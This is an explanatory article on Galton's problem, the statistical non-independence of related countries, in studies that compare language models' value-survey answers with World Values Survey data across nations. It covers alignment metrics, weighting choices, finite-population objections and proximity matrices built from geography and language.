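# Non-independent cultures in cross-cultural studies of AI values

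## Why countries are not separate pieces of evidence

Galton's problem is that societies may resemble each other because of common descent or borrowing, which makes it hard to draw inferences from comparing them. It is named after Francis Galton, a British statistician who raised it in 1888 against an early statistical study in anthropology. Economists and psychologists who compare countries also face it, as do researchers who have asked in the past few years whose values an AI language model reflects. These researchers usually compare the model's survey answers with those of people in 40 to 110 countries, and they treat each country as one data point. Portugal and Brazil then count as two pieces of evidence, just as Portugal and Japan would, even though Portuguese settlers brought Brazil much of its language, religion and law.

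In a typical study, researchers give a language model the questions from the World Values Survey (WVS). They then score how closely the model's answers match those of respondents in each of about 65 countries. Finally, they correlate the scores with national wealth or a measure of how Western each country is. If the correlation is positive and significant, they report that the model leans towards the rich West.

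### From a questionnaire to a correlation

The World Values Survey (WVS) has repeatedly surveyed values in national samples since 1981. Interviewers ask, for instance, whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful, and how important it is, from 1 to 10, to live in a democratically governed country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 93,728 respondents in 64 countries in the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) counts 66 countries. The totals may differ partly because the papers define a country differently. Zhou and colleagues list Great Britain and Northern Ireland separately, and Hong Kong and Macau as well, so two parts of one state can enter the analysis as two data points.

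A model can answer the same question differently each time, so many researchers ask it repeatedly and record how often it picks each option. They then use these frequencies to compute an alignment score, which measures how closely the model's answers match those of one country's respondents.

One common method compares a country's average answer to each question with the model's. Researchers either correlate the two sets of averages, where a score near 1 means the model's averages are high where the country's are high, or average the squared differences between them. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a variant that reduces the averages on ten questions to two coordinates and plots countries and models on the same map.

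Averages hide a good deal. A country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 has the same mean, 5.5, as a country where everybody sits in the middle. The other common way therefore compares whole distributions of answers. Zhou and colleagues use a similarity based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions *P* and *Q* lie from their midpoint:

$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$$

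Here $p_i$ is the share of the model's runs that chose option *i*, and $q_i$ is the share of the country's respondents who did. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the model chooses "most people can be trusted" in 90% of its runs and 60% of a country's respondents choose it, the divergence is about 0.09 and the similarity is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The country's score is the average similarity over all questions. For questions on a 1-to-10 scale, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* prefers the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for the order of the options, so a model that answers 9 where people answer 10 is closer than one that answers 2.

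The choice of measure matters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) scored four models under several prompting methods and found a correlation of only 0.47 between the mean squared difference and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distributional measure. The paper also used the mean squared difference to compare pairs of countries, with no model involved. The difference was 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

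Those two numbers affect how many separate scores a study has. The square root of a mean squared difference behaves like a distance on a map, so a model's distance from Britain can differ from its distance from the United States by at most the distance between the two countries, which is about 0.095. Any model's American score therefore narrows the range of its possible British scores. For Germany and Iran, the maximum difference is 0.26.

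The other axis of the typical study is wealth, Westernness or a WEIRD score. WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, a label for the populations that most psychology has studied. Zhou and colleagues rate each country on years of schooling, industrial performance, national income per head and political rights, and add a yes-or-no rating for "Western". They rescale the five ratings to a common range and average them. The "Western" rating follows political scientist Samuel Huntington's classification, which is based on language, religion and shared historical roots. One of the five ratings therefore directly reflects common history, so a correlation with the WEIRD score partly compares one group of historically related countries with all the others.

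### What independence is, and what hangs on it

Two observations are statistically independent when knowing one doesn't help you predict the other beyond what you already knew about the population they come from. The probability of both *A* and *B* is then the probability of *A* times the probability of *B*.

Take a pollster who wants to know how many people in a town watch television in the evening, and who asks two people in the same household. They share a set and a living room, and the second answer mostly repeats the first. If each answer has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between the two is $\rho$, their average has variance

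$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

The second interview halves the variance if the two people are strangers ($\rho = 0$) and adds nothing if they always watch together ($\rho = 1$). The pollster's estimate may still be right on average across households, but treating correlated interviews as independent overstates its precision.

P-values and confidence intervals both depend on the number of independent observations. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the two quantities were unrelated. Calculating it requires knowing how far correlations vary from zero by chance, and they vary more when there are fewer independent observations. With 65 independent countries, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.24, positive or negative, about 5% of the time, so an observed correlation of 0.30 passes the usual 5% test. Now suppose the 65 countries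 hold only as much information as 16 independent ones (an invented figure; statisticians call the true one the effective sample size). The threshold rises to 0.50, and 0.30 no longer passes. The 95% confidence interval around 0.30 widens from between 0.06 and 0.51 to between −0.23 and 0.69, which includes both weak negative and strong positive correlations.

The 93,728 respondents do not add data points to a correlation across countries. Interviewing more people in Peru makes the estimate of Peru's average more precise, but Peru still counts as one point.

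Critics of cross-national work sometimes overlook that regression requires independence of the residuals, the parts of the countries' scores that the regression line leaves unexplained, rather than of the scores themselves. If wealth explained everything that Norway and Sweden have in common, their similarity would not be a problem. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, attribute the problem to the structure that remains in the residuals when a model leaves out the ties between nations. That structure inflates the false positive rate, which is how often a method reports a relationship when none exists.

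Ties between countries are most misleading when both variables follow them. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* explains that two unrelated traits are likely to correlate more strongly if both spread geographically than if both change at random. For example, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are all rich, and a model trained mostly on English text might match all four closely. They would then cluster in the upper right corner of a scatterplot of alignment against wealth, and a naive regression would treat them as four independent pieces of evidence that wealth goes with alignment. But the four countries share a language and much else because of a single history of British settlement. The same cluster would appear if language fully explained the alignment and wealth had no effect.

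An analysis that doesn't correct for ties between countries assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe. This is a strong assumption about history, and it is false for most cultural traits. In *Parasites and politics*, Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) rightly reject the argument, sometimes made, that leaving the ties out is cautious because nobody knows the true family tree of nations.

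### Tylor's table and Galton's objection

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor tried to show that the study of customs could be as rigorous as the natural sciences. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, published the next year, he tabulated marriage and descent rules for "roughly three-hundred and fifty" peoples and looked for what he called adhesions, customs that occur together more often than chance would allow.

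In one of Tylor's examples, a husband had to avoid his wife's relatives in 45 of the 350 peoples, and in 8 more the avoidance ran both ways between the couple and their in-laws. Together that is 53 peoples, or 15%. A little over thirty peoples named a parent after the child, so that a man became "father of Mary". If the two customs were unrelated, about 15% of these peoples, or between four and five, should also have practised the avoidance. Tylor put the chance figure at four and counted fourteen. He also counted twenty-two peoples that named the father after the child and had the husband live among his wife's family, where he expected eleven. From patterns like these he argued that institutions had developed in a regular sequence, from the maternal line towards the paternal, through causes at work on all of humankind.

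Galton, in the chair at the meeting, objected that some of the peoples might have taken their customs from a common source. The customs would then be duplicate copies of one original, as Bromham and colleagues report his wording. Galton's remarks appeared with Tylor's paper, and the bibliographic record of the discussion places them on page 270 of the 1889 volume, which is why some writers date the problem to that year. (Claessens and colleagues write that anthropologists have known of it for over 200 years, which is too long by several decades if the count starts with Galton.)

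The objection concerns the number of coincidences expected by chance. Multiplying 15% by thirty-odd makes sense only if each people is a separate trial. Suppose ten of Tylor's fourteen coincidences came from a single ancestral people that happened to have both customs and passed them on to ten descendant peoples. Then the combination arose independently only five times, and the number expected by chance would have to shrink too, because the duplicates also lengthen the list of peoples. Tylor could not tell from his table of customs whether this had happened. He needed to know which peoples had descended from or learned from others.

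The American anthropologist Naroll (1961) named the difficulty in *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem*. He separated "functional" associations, in which two customs occur together because one supports the other, from "historical" ones, in which they occur together because they spread together. He also allowed for a mixed kind, in which people borrow a custom from their neighbours and then keep it because it suits how they live. Evidence of borrowing therefore does not by itself refute a causal claim.

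Biologists faced the same problem with species, which share traits because they share ancestors. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein showed that this causes the usual statistical tests to overstate their results. Researchers now treat Galton's problem as a case of autocorrelation, which *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes as similarity between observations that is associated with their proximity in space or evolutionary time.

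### Four sources of likeness

Descent is similarity inherited from a common ancestral culture. Claessens and colleagues give the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which are 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar languages and customs because both go back to one Polynesian population more than a thousand years ago. They also cite the English, French, Spanish and Portuguese settlements in the Americas, which still resemble the countries that founded them. Similarity from descent follows the branches of a language tree, so it can link countries that are far apart. AI studies can easily include several countries from the same branch. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) covers thirteen countries but uses only seven interview languages, including Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, and Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

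Diffusion is similarity that societies, often neighbours, acquire through contact, borrowing or imposition. When ideas spread from village to village or by trade, the resulting similarity decreases with distance and depends little on language family.

A shared environment can make countries alike even if they have had no contact. Economists have attributed part of the similarity in Zambia's and Tanzania's economic development to their similarly rugged terrain. Climate and disease have the same effect, and because both vary with distance from the equator, countries at similar latitudes can be alike even on continents that had little contact with each other. Bromham and colleagues point out that any two traits with a gradient from the tropics to the poles will correlate, whether or not one affects the other.

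Countries can also resemble each other because they shared institutions. *The Use of Cross-Cultural Research Methodology in the Study of Deep History* argues that researchers who measure only distance and language family overlook membership in the same world religion or empire. Estonia, Armenia and Kazakhstan all had Soviet schools and courts until 1991, though Estonian, Armenian and Kazakh belong to three different language families and Tallinn is thousands of kilometres from Almaty. Imposing institutions from a capital is, strictly speaking, a form of diffusion, but the resulting similarities stop abruptly at old frontiers, a pattern that neither a table of distances nor a language tree will show.

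In practice, these patterns overlap. Finland and Sweden are neighbours with a similar climate, and until 1809 they formed one kingdom with one Lutheran church, but their main languages are unrelated. If Finns and Swedes give similar answers about trust, shared linguistic descent is an unlikely reason, but proximity, climate and shared history could each explain the similarity.

Cultures can change within a generation, so Bromham and colleagues recommend testing whether related societies still cluster. Related societies do still cluster in the WVS. Across 903 pairs formed from 43 countries, *The Culture Within* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the geographic distance separating two countries and the difference in their survey answers. This correlation is modest, and geography alone would be a poor guide to a country's values. Ancestry seems to matter more consistently. Claessens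 and colleagues found strong evidence of shared cultural ancestry in both main dimensions of WVS values, which run from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. The evidence for an effect of spatial proximity was strong for the first dimension but equivocal for the second.

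## Deciding whether a claim needs independent countries

Related countries give similar survey answers, but this is a problem for only some claims about AI models. Canada's resemblance to the United States doesn't affect whether a model's answers are closer to those of Americans than to those of Egyptians, but such resemblances matter a great deal for the claim that models match rich countries better than poor ones. Studies of AI values make four kinds of claim: descriptions of named countries, averages over cultures, relationships across countries, and forecasts for cultures that nobody has tested.

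A single study can make several kinds of claim. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies find behaviours such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. One finding is a description. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Another is an average over the societies, in which GPT-5's estimates differed from the survey results by 0.87 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The third is a relationship, and it is the only one that needs many independent societies. The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77.

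### Descriptions and relationships

Describing two countries means comparing two measured numbers. The uncertainty comes from the measurement, and it depends on how many people the interviewers reached, whether those people represent the country, and how much the model's answers vary from run to run. In Eriksson and colleagues' benchmark, students made up an average of 70% of each society's respondents, which is a more serious problem for a statement about Egypt than the non-independence Galton raised.

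However, some descriptions depend on an average across the sampled countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ranks 20 countries by a ratio. It divides the distance between a country's survey scores and the 20-country average by the distance between those scores and the models' answers. The United States came first with 1.99, ahead of Germany with 1.13. The researchers looked for countries whose main language is fairly exclusive to them, and the list does not include Britain, Canada or Australia. Adding those three would probably pull the average towards the United States and lower the American ratio, even if the models' answers stayed the same.

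When a claim is about a relationship between variables, each country serves as a test of a general rule, and related countries partly repeat the same test. Claessens and colleagues simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other. The false positive rate of ordinary regressions, which should be 5%, reached 77% when both variables were strongly clustered in space and 36% when both strongly followed shared cultural ancestry.

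The wording of a claim does not always show whether it is only about the countries studied. "Alignment falls with cultural distance" could mean only that, in these 65 countries, alignment was lower where distance was greater. A good test is to rewrite the claim so that it lists the countries. If the authors would accept that version as all they meant, the claim is a description and they can drop the p-value. Most would not, because they go on to explain the pattern by the training data or to suggest what developers should change.

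### What an average counts

Suppose a study scores a model on 65 countries (the figures are invented). Thirty-five of them belong to two clusters of closely related countries, and the model's alignment score is 0.80 in each. The other thirty belong to six clusters, and the score is 0.50 in each. The mean over countries is

$$\frac{35\times0.80+30\times0.50}{65}=0.66$$

and the mean over clusters is

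$$\frac{2\times0.80+6\times0.50}{8}=0.575$$

The usual 95% confidence interval around the first figure runs from 0.62 to 0.70, so it excludes the second. Widening the interval to allow for related countries would leave its centre at 0.66. The first figure differs from the second because two cultural traditions that happen to be divided among many states supply more than half of its data points.

The two means differ by an amount that depends on the cluster sizes $n_g$ and the cluster scores $s_g$:

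$$\text{mean over countries}-\text{mean over clusters}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_g,s_g)}{\bar n}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average cluster size. If large clusters score no higher or lower than small ones, the covariance is zero, the means are equal, and dependence affects only the error bar. When scores do vary with cluster size, medical statisticians call this informative cluster size. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a treatment with an effect of 5 in three hospitals of 10 patients and an effect of 1 in three hospitals of 100. The average effect is 1.4 over patients and 3 over hospitals, and both figures are correct.

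The mean over countries measures how well the model matches, on average, a country picked at random from the list. That suits an international body in which every state has one vote. The mean over clusters weights each cultural tradition equally, which is closer to what people usually mean by "the world's cultures", but it depends on how someone draws the clusters. Splitting one of the two high-scoring clusters in half, for example, raises the mean from 0.575 to 0.60. A researcher who weights by cluster should therefore try more than one reasonable grouping.

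A mean weighted by population describes the match for a person picked at random. If the 35 high-scoring countries held a fifth of the people, the weighted mean would be 0.56. Weighting can matter a lot in the World Values Survey. The 65 countries listed in *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) include at least ten Spanish-speaking societies in the Americas. An unweighted mean gives those ten together ten times the weight of India, which has about four times their combined population.

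A 2016 essay on Econlib defends population weights because one gigantic society can teach us more than two tiny islands. It raises the question of why treating the whole European Union as one data point would be any worse than treating another large country as one. If the Union became a single state, a mean over countries would change even if no European had changed their mind, while a mean over people would stay the same. But population weights help only with questions about people. In a study of why models match some societies better than others, India still provides one alignment score, however large its population.

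A statistical model can also set the weights without the researcher noticing. Kahan and colleagues warn about models with random effects, which estimate how far each cluster departs from the overall mean. Such a model weights clusters by their size and by how alike their members are. Applied to countries, its estimate would be close to the mean over countries if countries in a cluster had little in common, and close to the mean over clusters if they were almost identical. In between, it would match neither mean exactly. In *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus framework for trials that randomise whole groups, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) ask investigators to state how they weight individuals and groups. Researchers studying AI values could state how they weight countries and clusters in one sentence.

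### Forecasts for untested cultures

Developers want to know how a model will do in places that no survey has reached. Relatedness between countries is a problem here, but it also provides information. In the invented example, 0.80 is a sensible guess for an untested country from one of the two high-scoring clusters. For a country from a ninth cluster, the best guess is 0.575, with a 95% prediction interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.92. Even that wide interval rests on the generous assumption that the eight known clusters are a random sample of all clusters.

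Researchers usually check forecasts by holding some countries back. *DVMap* (2026) trained models on data from ten countries and reports that its largest model gained an average of 5.3% in accuracy on countries outside those ten, including Nigeria and Pakistan. *CuMA* (2026) tested demographic profiles held out of training and found that accuracy fell by only 2.12%, averaged over cultural clusters with equal weight. Its system sends an unseen profile to components trained on culturally close groups, so the small loss applies to profiles with close relatives in the training data. A test for cultures without such relatives would have to hold back whole clusters.

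### The objection that the countries are the whole population

There are fewer than 200 countries in the world. Pollet (2013), in *Much ado about p*, argued that p-values make little sense for a study that covers nearly all of them, because there is hardly anything left to infer. Statisticians have a correction for samples that take up much of a population. They multiply the standard error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

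where *N* is the number of countries that exist and *n* the number studied. When *n* equals *N*, the standard error is zero. If Pollet is right, Galton's problem disappears along with it, since dependence cannot inflate an error of zero.

Few AI studies come close to that case. With 65 of 195 countries, the correction shrinks the standard error by only 18%, and it assumes that the researchers picked the countries at random. In practice, they generally use whichever countries the surveys cover. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) needed countries with at least three surveys since about 1999, which left 40. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* uses 88 countries, compared with 107 in an earlier study, mainly because several European countries lacked data on some questions.

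The objection still deserves an answer when a study does cover every country. Quillien (2015), in *Population finiteness is not a concern for null hypothesis significance testing*, replied with an analogy to a die. Someone who rolls a die many times and then destroys it can still ask whether it was fair. Similarly, biologists who correlate disease with test scores across all 50 American states want to learn about human brains, and use the states only because they are convenient. Pollet answered in *Grounding the data* (2015) that nobody had defined this wider population, and that American states would be a badly biased sample of it. Canadian provinces, for example, have no chance of being included.

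Each of them is right about a different kind of claim. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, show where the line runs. With data on all 50 states, the difference in average earnings between states with a high minimum wage and the rest is simply a fact, and its standard error should be zero. The effect of the minimum wage is different, because nobody observes what the high-wage states would have earned without it. For countries with and without some trait, the variances of the two estimates are

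$$V_{\text{description}}=(1-f_a)\,\frac{v_a}{m_a}+(1-f_b)\,\frac{v_b}{m_b}$$

$$V_{\text{effect}}=\frac{v_a}{m_a}+\frac{v_b}{m_b}-\frac{v_d}{m_a+m_b}$$

The study includes $m_a$ countries that have the trait, a share $f_a$ of all such countries, and $m_b$ that lack it, a share $f_b$. The variance $v_a$ measures how much outcomes would differ between countries if all had the trait, $v_b$ measures how much they would differ if none did, and $v_d$ measures how much the effect varies. When the study includes every country, the first variance is zero, but the second generally is not. If the effect is the same everywhere, the second equals the ordinary textbook formula.

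A claim that wealth raises alignment is about an effect of this sort. It concerns how well a model would match Kenya if Kenya were as rich as Norway, and a complete list of countries does not contain the answer. The second formula also assumes that chance handed out the trait country by country. History often handed it out in bundles, as when British settlement shaped the wealth and language of several countries at once. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, note in passing that the need to allow for clusters depends on how units entered the sample and how they received the trait. If a few historical events settled which countries became rich, the number of those events matters more than the number of countries, so Galton's problem returns even when no country is missing. (Whether wealth is the cause at all is a further question.)

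Forecasts may also concern cases beyond the list, such as the same countries in ten years, or peoples such as the Kurds who have no state of their own and so never appear as a data point. The blog post *Instructors are trying their best but they are busy* makes a similar point about a Dutch course that asked students for a 95% confidence interval for the share of democracies among all 193 countries. The post agrees with a reader that the exercise makes no sense, since the students could just count. It would accept an interval for the chance that an attempted coup succeeds, calculated from 185 past attempts, because that estimate also applies to the next attempt.

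The objection is therefore right about descriptions, and about averages over a complete list of countries that aren't generalized beyond it. Even then, the figures of 0.66 and 0.575 would both be exact, and the researcher would still have to choose between them. Once every country is in the data, the true relationship is fixed, but researchers who interview a sample of people in each country can only estimate it. Pollet therefore goes too far in saying that it is certain whatever the measurement error.

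Pollet is also right that researchers who report a p-value should define the wider population. Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, reviewed 13 medical studies of whole populations that reported p-values or confidence intervals, and only two mentioned a wider group to which the results might apply. Michler and Josephson (2021), in *Recent Developments in Inference*, ask economists to write down what they assume about the process behind their data and how that assumption might fail. Researchers studying AI values would need to say whether their result concerns the countries surveyed, all countries that exist today, or whatever makes a model match one society better than another.

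| Claim | Does dependence matter? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Description: "closer to the United States than to Egypt" | Hardly | Report the error from respondents and model runs, and leave out p-values across countries |
| Average: "mean alignment is 0.66" | Yes, for the mean and its error bar; for a complete list of countries, only the weighting matters | State the weights, and compare means by country, cluster and population |
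| Relationship: "alignment falls with cultural distance" | Yes, strongly, even with every country included | Allow for ties between countries, and name the process or wider population |
| Forecast: "it will work in untested cultures" | Yes, and close relatives make the test easier | Hold back whole clusters, and report errors separately for cultures without tested relatives |

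## Measuring the dependence and what it costs

To evaluate the claim that alignment rises with wealth across 65 countries, researchers need to estimate how much those countries duplicate one another's information. They first record how closely each pair of countries is tied, then check whether tied countries score similarly on the study's variables, and finally calculate how many independent countries would have given the same precision.

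### Turning distance and language into numbers

A proximity matrix records the ties between countries. It has one row and one column per country, and each cell holds a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how close the two countries are. Claessens and colleagues built one matrix from geography and another from language, both covering 269 nations, many of which are not sovereign states.

For the geographic matrix they measured the distance between two capitals over the earth's surface, took its logarithm, rescaled the logarithms to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted the result from 1. The simplest way to do the rescaling is to divide by the largest value:

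$$g_{lm}=1-\frac{\log d_{lm}}{\log d_{\max}}$$

Here $d_{lm}$ is the distance between the capitals of countries *l* and *m*, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance in the table, which can be at most about 20,000 km. Lisbon is roughly 500 km from Madrid and 7,300 km from Brasília, so Portugal's proximity is 0.37 to Spain and 0.10 to Brazil.

With the logarithm, each doubling of the distance lowers the proximity by the same 0.07, so high proximities occur mostly between neighbours. Matthews, Passmore and colleagues (2016), in *Shared Cultural History as a Predictor of Political and Economic Changes*, left the logarithm out and used $(d_{\max}-d_{lm})/d_{\max}$. On that scale Portugal's proximity is 0.98 to Spain and 0.64 to Brazil, so Brazil counts as fairly close. How fast similarity fades with distance differs between variables, and some models estimate the rate from the data. Claessens and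 colleagues did so in their reanalysis of older studies, and estimated the spatial autocorrelation at 1,000 km to be 0.96 for traditional values and 0.42 for economic growth, though the interval for growth ran from 0.07 to 0.90.

Measuring the distance between countries also requires choosing a point to represent each one. Bromham and colleagues used the middle of each state's territory. The middle of Russia is in Siberia, nearer to Mongolia than to Finland, so Matthews and colleagues moved the points for Russia and Canada towards where most people live. Using capitals avoids the largest of these errors.

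The linguistic matrix starts from a family tree of languages. Claessens and colleagues joined all the families in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, under a single root. The proximity of two languages *j* and *k* is

$$s_{jk}=\frac{n_r-n_i}{n_r}$$

where *i* is the most recent common ancestor of the two languages. The number $n_i$ is the length of the longest path between that ancestor and any language below it, counted in branching points, and $n_r$ is the same count for the root. Suppose the longest path to the root has 10 steps and the longest path to the ancestor that Dutch shares with French has 8 (both figures are invented). Dutch and French then have a proximity of (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. Dutch and Finnish meet only at the root, so theirs is 0. Dutch has a proximity of 1 to itself.

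Most countries have several languages, so the proximity of two countries is a weighted sum over all pairs of languages:

$$w_{lm}=\sum_j\sum_k p_{lj}\,p_{mk}\,s_{jk}$$

The weight $p_{lj}$ is the share of people in country *l* who speak language *j*, and $p_{mk}$ is the share in country *m* who speak language *k*. Claessens and colleagues included every language spoken by at least one person in a thousand. If 60% of Belgians speak Dutch, 40% speak French, everybody in the Netherlands speaks Dutch, and the proximity of French and Dutch is 0.2, then the proximity of the two countries is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is the average proximity between the languages of a random Belgian and a random Dutch person.

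When the same formula compares Belgium with itself, the sum is 0.62, because two random Belgians speak the same language only 52% of the time. Belgium therefore looks closer to the Netherlands than to itself, and an analyst has to overwrite the diagonal of the matrix. In an online tutorial with code, Claessens sets every nation's distance from itself to zero, then divides all distances by the largest one among the countries in the analysis. Because of that division, adding or dropping a distant country changes the proximity of every other pair.

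### What a language tree misses

The formula for $s_{jk}$ counts levels of classification and ignores dates. Linguists have divided some families much more finely than others, so an extra level doesn't necessarily mean an extra thousand years of separation. Bromham and colleagues found that this problem is worst in a tree that contains only the sampled countries. If every branch has the same length, the tree predicts as much similarity between Iran and India as between the Netherlands and Belgium. They therefore adjusted the branch lengths using published estimates of the age of each language family. Claessens and colleagues avoided the worst of the error by using the full world tree, where the common ancestor of Persian and Hindi is much closer to the root than that of two varieties of Dutch. However, the branch lengths in that tree are still counts of levels.

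There is also some doubt whether remote common ancestry should count at all. In *Diffusion and Inheritance of Language and Culture*, Holman, Wichmann and colleagues (2015) compared languages and cultures in three worldwide databases. Similarity fell with geographic distance even between cultures without a known common ancestor, a sign of diffusion. But remotely related cultures were no more alike than unrelated ones. A proximity of 0.2 may be fair for Dutch-speaking and French-speaking countries, but it probably overstates what Dutch-speaking and Hindi-speaking countries still share. An easy check is to replace small proximities with zero and rerun the analysis.

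A language tree also can't show how long ago two populations that speak the same language separated. Portugal and Brazil both speak Portuguese, so their linguistic proximity is close to 1. Matthews and colleagues dealt with this by adding colonial history to the tree. They treated the national branches of one language as dialects and dated the split from historical records, for example from the year of independence. This puts the split between Brazil and Portugal about two centuries ago. If the deepest split in the tree is 8,000 years old, their proximity is 0.975, so the refinement changes little in a regression. Colonial history matters more for former colonies where most people speak an indigenous language. Matthews and colleagues left these out, and a matrix based on speakers gives them a low proximity to the old colonial power even where its courts and schools survive. Bromham and colleagues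 instead assigned one main language to each state, and often chose the colonisers' language because it reflected the dominant political culture.

*Weight Matrices for Cultural Proximity* offers a ready-made language matrix for 216 nations and pairs it with one for physical distance, on the view that language reflects shared descent and distance reflects borrowing between cultures. Other researchers have tried measuring cultural proximity with religion, genes, trade and the surveys themselves.

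Religion links some countries that a language tree treats as unrelated, such as Indonesia and Egypt. So far, though, it has been a weaker predictor than language. *Shared Cultural Ancestry Predicts the Global Diffusion of Democracy* (2022) reports that the democratic status of a nation's linguistic relatives predicted its own path years and even decades later, and that the status of its religious relatives did so less clearly. But that result concerns democracy, and religion is still the first tie to test for survey questions about God, divorce or abortion.

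Genetic distance measures how long ago two populations separated, and economists use it as a stand-in for inherited customs rather than as a cause. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2015), in *Ancestry, Language and Culture*, found that it correlates positively with linguistic distance, religious distance, and a cultural distance computed from average answers to the World Values Survey. It has an advantage over linguistic distance where a country's people and language have different origins. In a related comparison, *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* plots 109 nations' combined scores on two value scales against the share of each population descended from Europeans. That share can differ a lot between two countries with the same official language.

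Trade and diplomacy create ties between countries that a family tree doesn't show. Bonikowski (2010), in *Cross national interaction and cultural similarity*, found that trade and joint membership of intergovernmental organisations strongly predict how similar two countries' cultures are. But a trade matrix is a poor choice for a study of wealth and alignment, because rich countries trade heavily with each other and the matrix would absorb part of the relationship being studied.

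Computing the distance between countries from the surveys themselves is close to circular, though it is the most tempting option because researchers already have the data. Countries with similar answers must have similar alignment scores, so a matrix of those similarities will always appear to explain the scores well. Researchers also cannot use it to separate descent from anything else that made the answers alike. If wealth changes people's values and thereby a model's alignment with them, controlling for closeness in values removes the effect of wealth too.

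Claessens and colleagues see merit in several of these measures and say the choice depends on the research question. *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, their reply to a critique, is more definite. In their simulations, spatial proximity worked best on data that had spread through space, and linguistic proximity worked best on data that had descended along a language tree. For alignment scores, language belongs in the matrix because related languages go with related values and because a model's training text is also divided by language. Geography belongs there as well. A study with many post-Soviet states needs another matrix, or at least an indicator, for their shared past.

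### Testing whether close countries are alike

A tie between two countries does no harm if they differ on the variable anyway. The usual test is Moran's *I*, a kind of correlation between each country's value and the values of the countries close to it:

$$I=\frac{n}{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of countries, $x_i$ is the value for country *i*, $\bar x$ is the mean, and $w_{ij}$ is the proximity of *i* and *j*, with $w_{ii} = 0$. Each pair adds a positive amount if both countries lie on the same side of the mean and a negative amount if they lie on opposite sides, and closer pairs count for more.

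Four countries, A, B, C and D, have invented wealth scores of 8, 6, 2 and 4. A and B are neighbours with a proximity of 1, as are C and D, and all other proximities are 0. The mean score is 5, so the deviations are 3, 1, −3 and −1. The deviations in each neighbouring pair multiply to 3, and each pair enters the sum twice, so the numerator is 12. The squared deviations add up to 20 and the factor in front is 4/4, so *I* = 4/4 × 12/20 = 0.6.

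The four scores can be paired in two other ways, which give −0.6 and −1. The average over all three pairings is −1/3, and in general a random arrangement has an expected value of −1/(*n* − 1) rather than zero. With 65 countries this is −0.016. Researchers get a p-value by shuffling the scores among the countries thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled *I* is at least as large as the real one.

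The size of *I* depends heavily on the proximity matrix. If every pair of countries had the same proximity, *I* would equal −1/(*n* − 1) whatever the data. A matrix full of middling proximities comes close to that case, so even a small *I* can fall far outside the range that shuffled data produce. An *I* of 0.4 from a table of shared borders and an *I* of 0.1 from a dense language matrix therefore do not show that borders matter more than language.

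### How much of the variation the ties explain

Claessens and colleagues estimated something easier to compare across matrices, the share of the variation between countries that each matrix explains. Their model splits a country's value into an overall mean and three departures from it:

$$y_i=a+G_i+L_i+U_i$$

The departures $G_i$ are more alike the closer two countries are on the map, the departures $L_i$ are more alike the closer their languages are, and the departures $U_i$ are independent. The linguistic share, which they call the cultural phylogenetic signal, is

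$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_L^2+\sigma_U^2}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one of the departures. The geographic share has $\sigma_G^2$ on top. Estimating both at once matters because Spain and Portugal are close on either measure, and a model with only one matrix would credit it with the work of both.

They used 277,676 responses from 116 nations for the two dimensions of the World Values Survey. They also analysed individualism and cultural tightness (how strictly a society enforces its norms). The table gives the approximate shares they used as reference points and the conclusions from their Bayes factors, which compare how well a share of zero and a share above zero fit the data.

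| Measure | Countries in the model | Geographic share | Linguistic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional vs. secular values | 116 | Strong evidence that it is above zero | About 50%; strong evidence that it is above zero |
| Survival vs. self-expression values | 116 | About 20%; evidence equivocal | About 80%; strong evidence that it is above zero |
| Individualism | 67 | Evidence equivocal | Strong evidence that it is above zero |
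| Cultural tightness | 57 | Strong evidence that it is zero | Strong evidence that it is above zero |

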